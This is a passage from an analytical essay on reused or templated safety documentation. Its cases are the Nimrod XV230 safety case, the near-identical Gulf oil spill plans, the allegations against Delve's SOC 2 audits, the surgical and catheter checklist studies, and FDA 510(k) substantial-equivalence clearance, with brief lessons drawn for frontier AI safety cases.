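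An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had escaped and touched part of the hot-air system. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the broader causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) two years later. Much of it is about the aircraft's safety case.

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. They were meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The requirement meant writing a safety case for the Nimrod, which had been in service since 1969. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted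 in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

In the review's executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that if its authors had taken proper care, they would have found the fire risks, and the ministry would not have lost the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several places where the safety case and the aircraft didn't match:

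| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay where the fire started had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in some areas, and was missing from some parts |
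| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

These errors were easy to spot. If the leak estimate was a rate per aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The ground crews who repaired the leaks could have corrected the estimate, and the flight crews knew when they used the duct. The mistake about fire suppression was probably worse than leaving the subject out. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, a reader who believed the bay had a suppression system would have had less reason to think hard about fire.

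Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people working on the safety case thought they were documenting what they already knew, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

A long safe record is evidence, but here it was weaker than it seemed. If a fleet flies n hours without a certain kind of fire, the record rules out only rates above about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours (an invented figure), its record would still be compatible with a true rate of one fire every 100,000 hours.

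The aircraft also changed over the period the record covered. Haddon-Cave found that engineers had introduced dangerous design flaws at three stages: the hot-air duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989. The RAF also used its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s, as they were getting old. One warning came in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod a few months before the safety case was finished. In a chapter of the review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, Haddon-Cave criticized managers for not monitoring leak trends or analyzing the history of duct failures.

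### How the reviewers missed it

The duct fire was on the list of hazards as number H73. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's project team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

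The form had partly worked, because it led someone to write down the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. But nobody then did the analysis, and two organizations that could have noticed the blank spaces didn't look.

The list still had a serious gap because the safety case didn't cover the danger from a valve just in front of the bay, which had released fuel during earlier refuelings. Haddon-Cave thought that the fuel had most likely overflowed through this valve during refueling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into the bay. People with experience of the aircraft might have pointed out the danger, but operators at the Nimrod's base didn't know that the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

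According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve released fuel and the duct carried hot air, as designed. Inspectors who tested each part separately could have passed them all, because the danger came from having them close together. Similarly, in the coding agent example, retesting the old checks would not have uncovered the new hazard.

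The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case reused the conclusion that the plane was safe and arranged the paperwork around it. Haddon-Cave did not accuse BAE of reusing another aircraft's safety case, so Nimrod is only partly a case of copying. But some of his criticisms of safety cases in general are directly about templates. He found that people often wrote safety cases only to comply with a rule and followed "the same, repetitive, mechanical format". Secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them.

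Haddon-Cave endorsed a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who had warned that safety cases can become routine through reuse. Kelly thought organizations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because the writers may be forcing each system's problems into an already accepted structure and thinking only about the hazards already in it. Auditors don't necessarily correct this. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector, who had told an earlier inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

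The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, he summarized his advice on safety cases. He said the ministry should call them "Risk Cases", which would make it harder to start by assuming safety. They should be short, easy to understand, accessible, proportionate to the risk, and "home-grown" rather than outsourced, with few documents. He also wanted a "questioning culture", in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you show me?"

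The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator on April 1, 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, credits the review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety. The safety cases themselves proved harder to fix. The new name evidently didn't last, since the authority's own manual calls them "Air System Safety Cases". The authority complains there that they are still too often a store of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it.

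### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eight weeks later, with oil still flowing, members of Congress questioned the heads of five oil companies. *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010) is the transcript.

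The committee had obtained each company's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf. Each plan was at least 500 pages long. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, told the companies that the content was "90 percent identical", though he didn't explain how the committee had measured this. The covers had the same pictures in different colors. In his *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010), the chair of the full committee said that a single contractor, the Response Group, had written all five plans, and he called them "cookie cutter" plans. BP and ExxonMobil both promised to "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation" if they couldn't control a leak, in sentences that were identical except for the company's name.

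Four of the plans, from BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, covered protecting walruses. Markey noted that walruses had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three of the plans gave a phone number for a University of Miami expert who had died in 2005, four years before the companies filed the plans.

The chief executives conceded that the walruses didn't belong in the plans. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil said regulation prescribed much of their content, including the computer models for predicting where oil would go. The walruses came from a broad study of marine mammals that companies used to prepare regional plans. John Watson of Chevron also pointed to guidelines from the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator. On the dead expert, James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said companies should update the plans more often, but that they were relying on the university rather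 than on one person.

Some of this is reasonable. If a caller could still reach the right department, listing the dead expert was a small error. The regulator also seems partly to blame for the uniformity. But a company required to consider sensitive wildlife can still check which animals live nearby.

The claims about capacity mattered far more than the walruses, which did no harm because nobody responding to the spill would have gone looking for them. BP had written that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. At the hearing, the highest estimate of the actual leak was about 40,000 barrels a day, less than a sixth of what BP had said it could handle. BP was capturing 15,000 barrels a day at the well. That figure leaves out oil that crews skimmed from the surface, but the response was clearly falling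 far short of the plan.

The companies had also planned to use much of the same equipment. All five relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation, and Waxman said that ExxonMobil and the other companies were counting on the same 22,000 gallons of chemical dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi, as BP. When large spills are rare, it is wasteful for every company to keep its own fleet. But sharing also means that a mistake in one plan is probably in all of them. Shell, for example, would have tried to plug a leaking well with the methods that had just failed at BP's.

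ExxonMobil had extensively customized the part of its plan on dealing with the media. Representative Bart Stupak noted that this appendix ran to 40 pages, compared with five pages on protecting wildlife and other resources and nine on removing oil. It included 13 prewritten press releases. If a reporter asked about criminal charges, staff were to reply that there were no grounds for them and that the event was "clearly an accident". A company does need to prepare to talk to the public during an emergency, but ExxonMobil had written its conclusion about the cause before there was an event to investigate. This is close to what Clarke calls a fantasy document, whose main purpose is to reassure an audience.

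The hearing has limits as evidence. Legislators had an interest in choosing the most embarrassing pages, although Joe Barton, a senior Republican who defended the companies' expertise, agreed that a "cookie-cutter" plan was no answer. The committee had direct evidence of failure only for BP. Waxman asserted in his written statement that the other companies "would do no better", but when he spoke, he said that one could "only wonder" whether they would. The spoken version is fairer, because no comparable spill had tested the others.

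Ten days after the hearing, Ed Markey's office (2010) announced a bill to make the companies update their plans. Companies could have deleted the references to walruses in an afternoon, but learning how to stop a leak in deep water was a much bigger job that new wording would not have helped with.

### Delve and the security reports

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps other companies obtain security certifications quickly. The best known of these in the United States is *SOC 2* (System and Organization Controls 2), a voluntary standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A company describes how it protects its customers' data, and an independent accounting firm examines the evidence and issues a report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company has designed suitable controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also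 tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

Large customers often insist on a SOC 2 report before they buy software, since they can't inspect every supplier themselves. The report is useful to them only if the auditor is independent. The accounting firm has to plan its own tests, weigh the evidence and reach its own conclusions, and it must not manage the company it is examining.

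In March 2026 an anonymous customer of the startup Delve accused it of breaking this rule on a huge scale (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The account draws on the experiences of people at several client companies and on files from a spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left open to the public. According to deepdelver, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared the same text, and Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before anyone had independently reviewed the evidence. Deepdelver also said that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, and accused both firms of approving reports without real checks.

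According to Deepdelver's account of using the product, the client could publish a "trust page", a public list of its security measures, before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) and practice runs at recovering lost data as completed, though neither had happened. In the software, the client could click to accept ten ready-made risks for the risk assessment, three invented incidents for the security drill, and minutes of board meetings that never took place.

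Delve has responded to the charge of copying by saying that the similarities come from standard templates. According to deepdelver, the company also flatly denied the allegations to customers and blamed jealous competitors.

Delve's explanation could account for a lot of identical text. Accountants use standard wording in their opinions so that readers notice any departure from it, and many small software companies use the same cloud providers and need similar policies. A count of matching reports therefore means little unless it is clear which parts match. The explanation is a good one if the shared text is mostly the auditor's opinion and the definitions, but much weaker if the reports have the same descriptions of different companies' systems, or the same test results. Reports produced with a competitor's software and a well-regarded auditor would show how much repetition is normal.

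A standard template can't explain all of the allegations, though. A blank form for board minutes is a template, but finished minutes of a meeting that nobody held are false evidence. If an auditor's conclusions existed before the auditor saw any evidence, the audit was not independent, even if every word in the report was original. Text comparison alone can't settle these points, but investigators could settle them with dated drafts, the auditors' working papers and the clients' own records.

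Deepdelver's account is an accusation, not the finding of a court, a regulator or an inquiry, and readers can't question its anonymous witnesses. The accusers also had their own reputations to protect. Deepdelver admits that its own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account a little more credible, since people rarely invent evidence against themselves. It also means that Delve may not be solely responsible. If the account is accurate, some customers signed statements they knew were untrue, while others may have believed what they signed.

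The clients that deepdelver names include the AI companies Lovable, which makes software that builds apps from a description; Bland, which makes AI phone agents; and Cluely, which makes an AI assistant. A bad audit report wouldn't prove that any of them had bad security, because a company can protect its data well and still hold a worthless certificate. None of the three is among the twelve developers in METR's comparison of frontier policies. SOC 2 also doesn't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It matters to frontier safety mainly because developers promise to keep their models' weights secure, and a regulator might be tempted to accept a security certificate as evidence that they do.

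### What the documents gave away

The cases differ in how much an outsider could have learned without access to the aircraft, the equipment or the client's records.

| | In one document | By comparing documents | Only from the system or its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Hazards left open and unclassified | The leak estimate, set beside maintenance data | No fire suppression, worn insulation, a duct in use throughout flight |
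| Gulf spill plans | Walruses | Identical sentences, shared contractors and dispersant | Whether the equipment could handle the spill |
| Delve (alleged) | Probably very little | The same text in hundreds of reports | Tests and meetings that never happened |

The most visible signs of reuse were mostly not what caused the damage. Removing the walruses would have made the spill plans look better but wouldn't have helped recover any more oil. Shell's plan apparently had no walruses, so a reviewer who checked only for silly mistakes would have passed it, but Waxman still judged it inadequate.

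Obvious mistakes also help show how carefully a document was reviewed, much as deliberately planted faults would. The spill plans contained an error that anyone familiar with the Gulf could have caught, and it was still there when the companies needed the plans. That is good evidence that nobody had read those pages carefully, and therefore that nobody had properly checked the harder claims near them. The open hazards in the Nimrod reports are even better evidence of poor review, because checking them was the reviewers' main task.

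Only someone who has several documents can compare them to detect copying. A business that received one SOC 2 report from one supplier could have found it convincing. Only Delve, its auditors and whoever had the leaked files could see hundreds of reports at once. A copied analysis would do the most harm in the evidence about each frontier model, which is similarly hard to compare because companies often keep it confidential.

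Duplicate text is also becoming a less reliable sign of reuse. A language model can rewrite the same empty plan for five companies in five different styles, and it would probably remove telltale errors like the walruses. A reviewer in 2026 who finds no matching sentences has learned much less than the committee would have in 2010. Comparing a document with the real system is as useful as ever, because rewriting the document doesn't change whether, for example, fire suppression is installed.

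### Failures get the inquiries

Congressional hearings examine spill plans that failed and leave out those that worked. Inquiries therefore show vividly how templates fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

Suppose 80 out of 100 companies use a template, and the other 20 write their own plans. Four of the template plans fail, and so does one of the others. The failure rate is 5% in both groups, so the template makes no difference. But an investigator who studied only the five failures would find the template in four of them and might well blame it. The same problem applies to any study that starts with disasters.

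Five oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had nearly the same spill plan, but only BP had the blowout, so the shared text can't explain why its well exploded. The plans covered how to respond to spills, not how to prevent them. At most, copying helps explain why the response went so badly. Even that is uncertain, because a company that had written its own plan in 2009 might also have had no good way to stop a leak in deep water.

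The link between the document and the deaths is stronger in the Nimrod case, because Haddon-Cave could trace a specific hazard from the list to the fire. But he read the safety case knowing where the fire had started, while the reviewers in 2004 had to judge a long list of hazards without knowing which one would matter. The danger may therefore look more obvious now than it did then, though that doesn't excuse QinetiQ for approving reports it hadn't read. Haddon-Cave's general criticisms also suggest that bad safety cases were common and accidents like this one were rare, since most aircraft don't have a fatal flaw for a bad safety case to miss.

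Deepdelver didn't start from a disaster, and the leak allegedly exposed reports for nearly all of Delve's clients, whether or not anything had gone wrong at them. But the people who investigated were dissatisfied customers, and satisfied customers had no reason to share their experiences. The account also doesn't show how often these clients had security breaches compared with similar companies that used other auditors. To find out whether a template prevents harm, researchers have to follow everyone who adopts it, even if nothing goes wrong, and compare them with those who don't.

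## Outcome studies of hospital checklists

Hospitals have come closest to running this kind of study, because they can count deaths and infections before and after they adopt a checklist. Researchers have followed two checklists especially closely, one for surgery and one for inserting catheters in intensive care. Both did very well in their first large studies, but the benefits were much harder to see when Ontario and England introduced the checklists far more widely.

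### From eight hospitals to a province

The surgical checklist has 19 items, based on guidelines from the World Health Organization. The team stops to go through the items aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm who the patient is and where they will operate, check that they have given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the needles and sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

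Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. Toronto General was one of the eight, and Ontario soon pushed its other hospitals to use a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 Ontario hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies and lists theirs as the largest.

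| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | about 109,000 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | about 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% (P = 0.003) | 0.71% to 0.65% (P = 0.13) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% (P < 0.001) | 3.86% to 3.82% (P = 0.29) |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, so neither of Ontario's changes qualifies.

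### Why the results differed

Ontario's result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death was from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That excludes a drop close to the size of the one in the eight hospitals, but Urbach's best estimate was a 9% reduction, which would save many lives across a province. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, researchers would need nearly 300,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many as the Ontario study had.

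The hospitals' starting points also differed. At the four original hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance (P = 0.18). At the other four, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's hospitals are much more like the first group, so there was never strong evidence that the checklist would save many lives there.

The original study was weaker than its P values make it seem. It had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected the results, though Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem. There were also only about 90 deaths, a small number for estimating how much a death rate has changed.

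Results at individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. One hospital in a high-income country completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, so doing the steps more often can't explain why its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study, or the drop may have been due to chance. At another hospital, in a poorer country, timely antibiotics seem to explain the improvement. The share of patients who received them on time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

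Besides the checklist, each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, training and information about its own weak points, and three of them changed where they gave antibiotics. A hospital that adopts only the checklist gets none of this.

Partial use may explain much of the remaining difference. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a team can tick every item without stopping to talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper use cuts deaths by a third and only a quarter of teams use the checklist properly. Deaths would then fall by about 8% overall, close to Urbach's estimate.

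### Later surgical studies

Some wider programs have coincided with fewer deaths. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist program with the rest of the state. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the program and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44 (Mathias, 2017). According to Becker's Hospital Review, the two groups had shown similar trends before the program.

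That makes the study more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the hospitals volunteered for the program and finished it, so they may have been improving in other ways. For the same reason, their results are weak evidence about compulsory checklists.

Scotland's experience is closer to a test of a mandate because its health service introduced the checklist nationally. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that deaths among surgical patients fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. The fall was fastest while hospitals were adopting the checklist, and patients who had not had surgery showed no similar improvement. A checklist can therefore probably still work when a government introduces it, though other changes in surgery could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

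Smaller studies are hard to interpret. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopedic patients in which deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6%. If the before and after groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of one or two deaths. In an American study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery halved, but deaths hardly changed, and an apparent rise in infections after heart surgery was not significant. Researchers who test many outcomes will sometimes find a significant change by chance.

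Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the 2009 study, said in a Harvard press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box." This explanation is plausible, but a checklist's designers could also use it to excuse any failure. To test it, someone has to watch how staff use the checklist.

### Michigan's bloodstream infections

Intensive care patients often need a central venous catheter, a tube that ends near the heart. Bacteria can enter the bloodstream through the tube, and the resulting infections are sometimes fatal. In 2004, hospitals in Michigan began a program to prevent these infections. The program's checklist had five steps: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, choosing a safer place for the catheter, and removing catheters that patients no longer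 needed.

In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues analyzed 375,757 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day) from 103 intensive care units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months (P < 0.002). The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

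The median could be zero even if the typical unit had not eliminated the risk of infection. A typical unit had about 150 catheter-days a month. At the final average rate, it would have an average of about 0.6 infections every three months, and none in roughly half of all quarters.

The program included much more than the checklist. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Units kept the necessary supplies together on a cart and received regular reports of their infection rates. The program's leaders also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, a disinfectant doctors needed to follow the checklist. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter, 84% had it in stock.

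*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that the program worked through social pressure as well as better hygiene. Staff from different hospitals met repeatedly, compared results and discussed how to deal with uncooperative colleagues. If a unit didn't send in its data, the program's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive. Hospitals could design their own checklists as long as they kept the main principles. The paper warns against "cargo cult quality improvement", in which people copy a program's visible form without the mechanisms that made it work, a mistake very close to shell-only transfer.

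They also drew on DiMaggio and Powell's theory that organizations imitate one another, but here imitation seems to have helped. As more units joined, others found it harder to stay out, and joining brought training and scrutiny along with the form. However, two of the five researchers had helped lead the program, and the team developed its explanation afterward from the leaders' accounts. Nobody had observed the wards during the program.

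### The same result in units that were still waiting

Between 2009 and 2011, England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat Michigan's success. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues) reports results from 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units. In adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups (P < 0.0001). In a simple before-and-after study, this 60% fall, to almost exactly Michigan's final rate, would have counted as a success.

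But units had joined in four groups at different times, and infections were falling just as fast in the units still waiting to join. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining. The decline did not speed up after staff received training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, although the program did not target them. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend across the health system.

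The program may still have helped. The waiting units had heard much of the same advice and faced the same pressure to improve, so they were not a true control group. The Department of Health had promoted nearly the same steps since 2007. English units also started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, so they had less room to improve.

The infection counts are also uncertain because English units varied widely in how often they took blood cultures, and a unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that, in response, a national group formed in 2011 to create a standard surveillance system.

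The program probably did have an effect in Michigan, although there was no comparison group and England's experience raises the question of whether Michigan's hospitals would have improved anyway. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later randomized trial in other hospitals, where those using the program improved faster than the general trend.

### What observers saw on the wards

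For the same study, researchers spent about 910 hours watching 19 English units, 17 of them in the program, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff at one of the 17 thought the program had transformed their care, staff at five said it had strengthened work already under way, and staff at the other 11 gave it little credit.

Staff were supposed to use the checklist while a doctor inserted the catheter, rather than as an audit form afterward. Eight of the 17 units understood this, and only two consistently did it. But hygiene during insertions was mostly good, even at the two units outside the program. Many of these units had learned the practices from earlier campaigns, so a reviewer who counted properly used checklists would have badly underrated them. A unit can cover the risks without using the checklist as intended, and the reverse is also possible.

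Few units adopted the parts of the program meant to change how people worked together. Only three of the 17 distributed the safety culture survey, and only three displayed their infection rates to staff. At one unit, the safety team met only by email. Units also had little contact with each other after the training days. A junior doctor described inserting catheters with no protection except gloves, because the senior doctor worked that way and wouldn't allow anything else.

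The unit that improved most had found that its infection rate was unexpectedly high. Its lead doctor asked experienced nurses to watch every insertion and interrupt mistakes, including those by senior doctors, and the rate fell to zero. At some other units in the same program, leaders were unwilling to act on high rates, and staff dismissed the data as unreliable.

The observers visited each unit for a limited time and did not formally audit its practices, so they may have missed later changes. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also could not verify the infection rates that units reported to them. One of the four researchers, Julian Bion, had been the program's senior clinical lead, but because their conclusions were unflattering, his role makes them somewhat more credible.

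### How far this applies to AI

These studies support only the conclusion that a checklist's results in one group of hospitals are a poor guide to its results in another, especially if the second group doesn't also get the training, supplies and authority to stop a procedure. They don't show that reusing a checklist makes patients less safe. None of the main studies compared a borrowed checklist with one that a hospital had written from scratch, which would be the most direct test.

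Hospitals also had an easier problem than AI developers. Catheters cause infections in much the same way in Michigan and in England, and doctors already had good evidence about how to prevent the infections. In the coverage formula, moving the checklist mainly changed the chance of stopping a known hazard, whereas in the earlier coding agent example, the mix of hazards changed too.

Hospitals also get more regular feedback, because they can count infections every month, while frontier safety frameworks mainly address disasters that developers hope will never happen. Even Ontario's roughly 215,000 operations were too few to settle whether deaths had fallen by 9%. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which nobody could confirm by counting. Developers can count more frequent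 failures, such as unsafe tool calls, but they then have to show that these failures help predict the rare disasters.

England's staggered start is worth copying for checks aimed at frequent failures. A developer that adds a new check to all its products at once may credit the check with an improvement that came from better models. If it starts with a few products, it can use the others to estimate how much improvement would have happened without the check.

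## Rules that accept similarity in place of a new assessment

Hospitals that borrowed a checklist still had to work on it themselves, but some regulators let a company skip part of an assessment if its new product is similar enough to an older one. The United States has allowed this for medical devices since 1976, and the EU's Code of Practice now allows it for AI models.

### Chains of similar devices

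The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally through a clinical trial. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer only has to show *substantial equivalence* to a device already on the market, called the *predicate*. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law.

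The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reproduces the definition that Congress adopted in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

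This is a sensible test for a single comparison, and it resembles Bartha's rule that an analogy can hold despite any difference that isn't critical. But the predicate may have reached the market by the same route. A device from 2010 may have been compared with one from 2000, which was compared with one from 1990, and so on back to a device already on sale in 1976. The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had systematically assessed those original devices individually, because the FDA's advisory panels had only sorted types of device into classes. Even if every comparison in the chain is correct, together they show only that the newest device is as safe as one whose safety nobody had systematically assessed.

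The comparisons aren't exact either. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how technology drifts when manufacturers repeatedly get clearance for devices that differ slightly from their predicates. Suppose each new device carries 5% more risk than the one before, too little for a reviewer to notice. After ten generations, the risk would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A reviewer who compared the tenth device with the original would be much more likely to notice the increase. But Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, points out that long chains make it hard to work out how a device's equivalence was established at all.

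One poorly supported device can also become the basis for many later ones. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each led to more than 100 later devices. None of the 11 had any clinical data in the FDA's public summaries, and six were missing summaries they should have had. The companies may have had unpublished data, but anyone relying on the public record could not see clinical evidence for the meshes on which the later devices were based.

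The best-known failure is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces it back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but a temporary exception from 1976 still let them use the 510(k) route in 2012. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA based the clearance on features such as the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint, and the size of its ball, which was similar to but larger than that of its predicates.

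By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy had withdrawn the implant in Australia in 2009, giving "declining demand" as a reason, and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

A list of shared features couldn't have predicted the 13% figure, which depends on how the joint behaves inside people over several years. Someone should also have been required to show that a difference like the larger ball was harmless.

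UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could still serve as a predicate for new devices, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had ruled against it.

### The verdict and the defense

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process, and in 2011 the institute recommended replacing it. The institute's committee concluded that the process was generally not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It also thought that adjustments could not fix this as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. William Vodra, a retired lawyer on the committee, said in MPO's *IOM Tells FDA to Scrap its 510(k) Review Program* that the process worked adequately in the short term but was "asking the wrong question."

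The equivalence test seems to have rarely stopped a submission. About 15% of the Class II and III submissions that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the Institute of Medicine reports that the FDA found 99.5% of these equivalent. That figure excludes submissions that never reached a decision, which may include weaker ones that companies gave up on.

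The committee saw no public health crisis and did not suggest that "all, many, or even any" of the cleared devices were unsafe. It thought that decades of use gave some confidence in the older devices, but that the available data were too poor for firm conclusions either way. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, appeared to reject the main conclusion, according to MedCity News. The FDA still uses the 510(k) process 15 years later.

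The FDA has good practical reasons to accept similarity in place of a new assessment. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, in 2011 the agency was clearing about 4,000 devices a year and fully approving about 50, and each approval cost it roughly $800,000. At that price, full review of all 4,000 would have cost about $3.2 billion a year, though simpler devices would presumably have been cheaper to review. Requiring clinical trials would also have delayed useful products, and changes such as a slight redesign of a wheelchair rarely need a trial.

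Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who co-wrote one of the main recall studies, argues in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that the 510(k) process "energizes innovation and competition" and needs more guidance but should not be abolished. The Institute of Medicine, however, found no data that could show whether the process helped or hindered innovation.

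### What recalls show

Recall counts are easy to misread. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* cites a count in which 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. But nearly all the devices the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) route, so they would account for most recalls even if they were unusually safe.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by following every device that came to market by either route between 2008 and 2017.

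| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious kind of problem | 0.8% | 5.2% |

These low rates are the strongest argument for the 510(k) process. But they don't show that clearance makes devices safer than approval does, because the approved devices were more dangerous and companies often monitor them more closely. A fair test would compare similar devices that took different routes. Fully approved devices also need monitoring. RAPS reports that Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 fully approved high-risk devices and found that most of what was known about them beforehand did not predict recalls.

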